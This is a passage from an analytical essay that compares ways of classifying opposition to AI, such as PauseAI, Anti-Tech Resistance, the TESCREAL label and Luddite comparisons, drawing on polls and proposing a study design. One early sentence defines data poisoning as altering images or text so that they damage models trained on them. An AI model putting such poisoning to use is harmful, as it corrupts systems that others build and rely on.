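People who simply stop using AI also fall outside it, though they may dislike the technology more than people who march for a treaty. An article published by Transforming Society, however, counts switching off as a way of contesting AI, and mentions reports that people are abandoning the language-learning app Duolingo over its use of AI.

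In a report, Can Şimşek and Ayşe Gizem Yaşar use the wider term "AI resistance", which covers protests, lawsuits, scholarly criticism and data poisoning (altering images or text so that they damage any model trained on them). *AI resistance* (2025), a summary of the report from the Berlin research institute HIIG, lists five reasons for resistance: economic and social worries, ethics, safety, threats to democracy, and environmental damage. Its example for safety is faulty medical diagnosis. The summary does not mention loss of control over AI, which is PauseAI's main argument, so that argument has no obvious place in the list.

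The summary also describes the target of resistance as "not technology per se" but the arrangements and inequalities of power around it. This is the opposite of Barman and Çakın's mistake. If resisters by definition do not oppose technology itself, no evidence could show that some do. Anti-Tech Resistance plainly does, so the definition either excludes the group or misdescribes it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites Şimşek and Yaşar's report when he calls current opposition to AI "a rehearsal of Luddism". He applies the label to resistance to job losses, efforts to limit the damage AI does in use, and warnings about existential risk. He wants to correct forecasts in which AI gradually takes power from people who never fight back. He argues that disruptive technologies have often provoked organised revolt and that AI might too, especially since many of the workers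 it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

Jedlička's comparison is reasonable as a prediction about conflict but doesn't work well as a classification, and he says that his historical comparisons are only aids to thought. He describes the Luddites as protesting against power looms, which was true mainly in Lancashire and Cheshire. A person who warns of extinction may have no job at stake and no objection to any existing machine. The comparison is about how opposition forms under pressure, so we learn little from it about what the opponents want.

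His criticism of the forecasts does point to a difference that the other schemes miss, between those who think society can control technology and those who don't. He objects to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Anyone who campaigns for a pause has to believe something like this. Ted Kaczynski did not, since he thought people could only destroy the technological system, not steer it.

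### A pro-technology family tree

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Barman and Çakın. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and greater abilities. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have similar hopes, including building superintelligent machines and settling space. The rationalists are an online community devoted to better reasoning, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky has been a leading figure. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

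Gebru and Torres set out the thesis in a paper that DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They wanted to explain why companies are trying to build AGI, and they trace the values behind much of that effort to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. According to the summary by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, people in these movements have both utopian and apocalyptic convictions about AI. The same person can expect AGI to bring paradise if it goes well and to end humanity if it goes badly.

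The lineage fits some prominent thinkers. Nick Bostrom hopes that superintelligence will end ageing, and he reads even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as wanting humanity to build it eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced scientists. Glendinning, by contrast, wanted to dismantle genetic engineering. Calling all of them "neo-Luddite" would group together people who disagree about nearly every technology except frontier AI.

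The TESCREAL label fits the wider movement much less well. Extinction Rebellion's members, striking screenwriters and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore did not come to oppose AI through transhumanism. The label also covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want nobody to build it yet, so it is little help in predicting who will support a pause. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative at all.

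The eugenics claim has some historical basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a movement's intellectual ancestry is weak evidence about what its members believe now, and it has no bearing on whether their arguments are good. A warning about AI could be correct even if the first people to give it hoped to live forever. Likewise, if PauseAI's ideas did come from Glendinning, that would not make them wrong.

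### Comparisons with earlier movements

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, studied researchers and technology workers who campaigned over AI between 2013 and 2019. He described them as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works and a common policy aim. One precedent was the nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Those scientists wanted to restrict a technology they understood and had often helped build, and few people would call them Luddites.

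Such communities tend to have more influence when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when they can reach decision-makers, act early, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought that AI researchers met most of these conditions in 2020. They are far less united on whether to pause AI development, since even safety researchers disagree widely about how great the danger is.

Belfield's other model was worker organising. AI specialists are scarce, so their employers have reason to listen. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US military, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Employees also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, but it fits this model poorly because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and workers who agree with their employer are hardly bargaining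 with it.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a closer match in its demands. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together, with each side able to check that the other had stopped. PauseAI wants a similar agreement for AI. The comparison is weaker on what people would give up, because freezing an arsenal would have required the public to give up almost nothing in everyday life, while an AI pause could delay medicines and other things people want.

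Genetically modified crops are a better comparison in that respect, because they also promised benefits. According to *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, protesters brought about an unofficial European moratorium on these crops in the late 1990s. They succeeded without any clear "warning shots", accidents that alert people to a danger. AI's opponents now have one in the attack on Hugging Face. The essay adds that small AI protests had attracted a great deal of press coverage, and that AI companies had by then probably spent less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had, though this could soon change.

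Several European governments had said they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and approvals resumed in 2004, but some countries kept banning cultivation. A critic of PauseAI could reasonably cite this as a case where opposition continued after a condition was met. It does not prove that the condition was insincere, since the people who set it may not be the ones who maintained the bans, and many shoppers had never wanted the crops.

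AI campaigners often look to the climate movement. In a comparison published by Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, thought that climate campaigners had turned scattered worries into a global demand, while protests over AI were still local and separate. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a report by the same group, which found most AI safety advocacy "insider-focused" and cut off from "broader public energy". The marches and walkouts of 2026 have changed that somewhat. Climate campaigners still have a large advantage because scientists broadly agree about the cause of global warming and have no comparable agreement about superintelligence.

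Two scholars of innovation explain resistance to technology more generally. Martin Bauer, who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compared resistance to bodily pain, which can signal that something needs attention even when the person feeling it is wrong about the cause. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma examined cases including coffee, margarine, farm machinery and genetically modified crops. He argued that people mostly resist losing income, identity or a way of life, and seldom object to novelty itself.

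Juma's account fits the croppers and the screenwriters very well, as well as Matilda da Rui's fear that people will lose political influence. It is less useful for someone who fears extinction, because everybody would lose and the loss would not be a side effect of the technology working as planned.

The schemes disagree most visibly when applied to PauseAI and Anti-Tech Resistance:

| Scheme | Sorts by | PauseAI | Anti-Tech Resistance |
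|---|---|---|---|
| Barman and Çakın | Fit with six principles | Fits; "radical" | Not in the sample, but would fit |
| Safety and ethics | Type of harm | Safety | Neither |
| Pi and colleagues | Demands on identifiable opponents | Public-interest group | Mostly outside, since no opponent could grant its main aim |
| HIIG | Opposition to the power relations around AI | Partly fits | Outside, since it opposes technology itself |
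| Gebru and Torres | Intellectual ancestry | Fits some thinkers it draws on | Outside |
| Belfield | Source of influence | Relies partly on experts | Neither expert network nor workplace campaign |

Only the first scheme puts the two groups together.

### Do people who want AI slowed distrust technology?

If most opponents of AI were neo-Luddites in the anti-industrial sense, people who want AI slowed would also tend to distrust other technologies. Polls show wide support for restrictions on AI, but that support isn't evidence of a broader distrust of technology. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe, and that group could include people who welcome other technologies as well as people who distrust them.

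A poll's wording and sponsor also matter. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a British poll that YouGov carried out with Control AI, another campaign group. It found that 74% considered it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Both groups wanted strict limits on AI. That does not make the figures false, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a ban, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned slower medical research.

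A March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab suggests that some of this support may be shallow. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction moved people least, scoring 14 out of 100. This appears to be the study that Andrew Ng cited against campaigners. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists funders that include the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, and the group works on AI safety, climate and animal rights movements. It therefore has an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to make extinction look weak.

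The trial measured which argument moves the general public, who may be quite different from PauseAI's members. Interviews are more helpful here. *Why They're Worried* (2023) drew on interviews with experts who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. Many sympathised with a pause, but none was confident it could happen, and few had signed because they agreed with most of the letter. One signatory, Simon Mendelsohn, wanted to give humanity more time to prepare. People who build AI for a living and want more time are unlikely to distrust technology in general, but those who agreed to be interviewed may not represent the tens of thousands who signed.

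GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, offers indirect evidence on whether opposition to AI reflects a general dislike of technology. Support for AI varies widely with the task and the setting. People who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more worried about particular risks. A general dislike of machines would produce more uniform answers. But these findings describe the public as a whole, and the minority who want a halt could still be unusually hostile to technology. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same people about a halt and about technology in general.

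### What a better study would measure

Researchers could start with groups whose positions are already clear, using Anti-Tech Resistance to represent the anti-industrial view, the Writers Guild the labour view, and a standards body the view that AI is acceptable under rules. Coders who did not know the study's purpose would read passages with the names removed and apply the five tests to each: scope, ground, lifting condition, burden of proof and attitude to success. The neo-Luddite label would have real support if the coders could not tell PauseAI's texts from those of Anti-Tech Resistance, and very little if they kept confusing PauseAI's texts with the standards body's.

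Texts reveal only what a group is willing to publish, so the researchers would also need to survey members. They could ask about vaccines, nuclear power, modified crops and driverless cars as well as AI, and put the same questions to a sample of the public. A randomised experiment could then separate the motives. Each person would read about a future AI system and say whether they still wanted a halt, with three details varied at random:

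- whether experts have proven that people can control the system
- whether one company or the public owns it
- whether it replaces most workers

This makes eight versions of the story. Proof that AI can be controlled should greatly reduce support for a halt among people who want one as a precaution. Public ownership and secure jobs should matter more to labour neo-Luddites. None of the changes should make much difference to people who oppose industrial technology as such.

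The movements' small size would limit such an experiment. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. If all of the roughly 300 people on the London march of February 2026 had taken part, the experiment could have reliably detected only differences of at least about 16 percentage points.

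People can also misjudge how they would react to an offer that nobody has made. Researchers could therefore ask each group to write down now what evidence or law would satisfy it and who should judge, then question the group again if any part of that came about. With the European rules on genetically modified crops, researchers would have asked the governments in 1999 whether labelling was all they wanted, and asked again in 2004.
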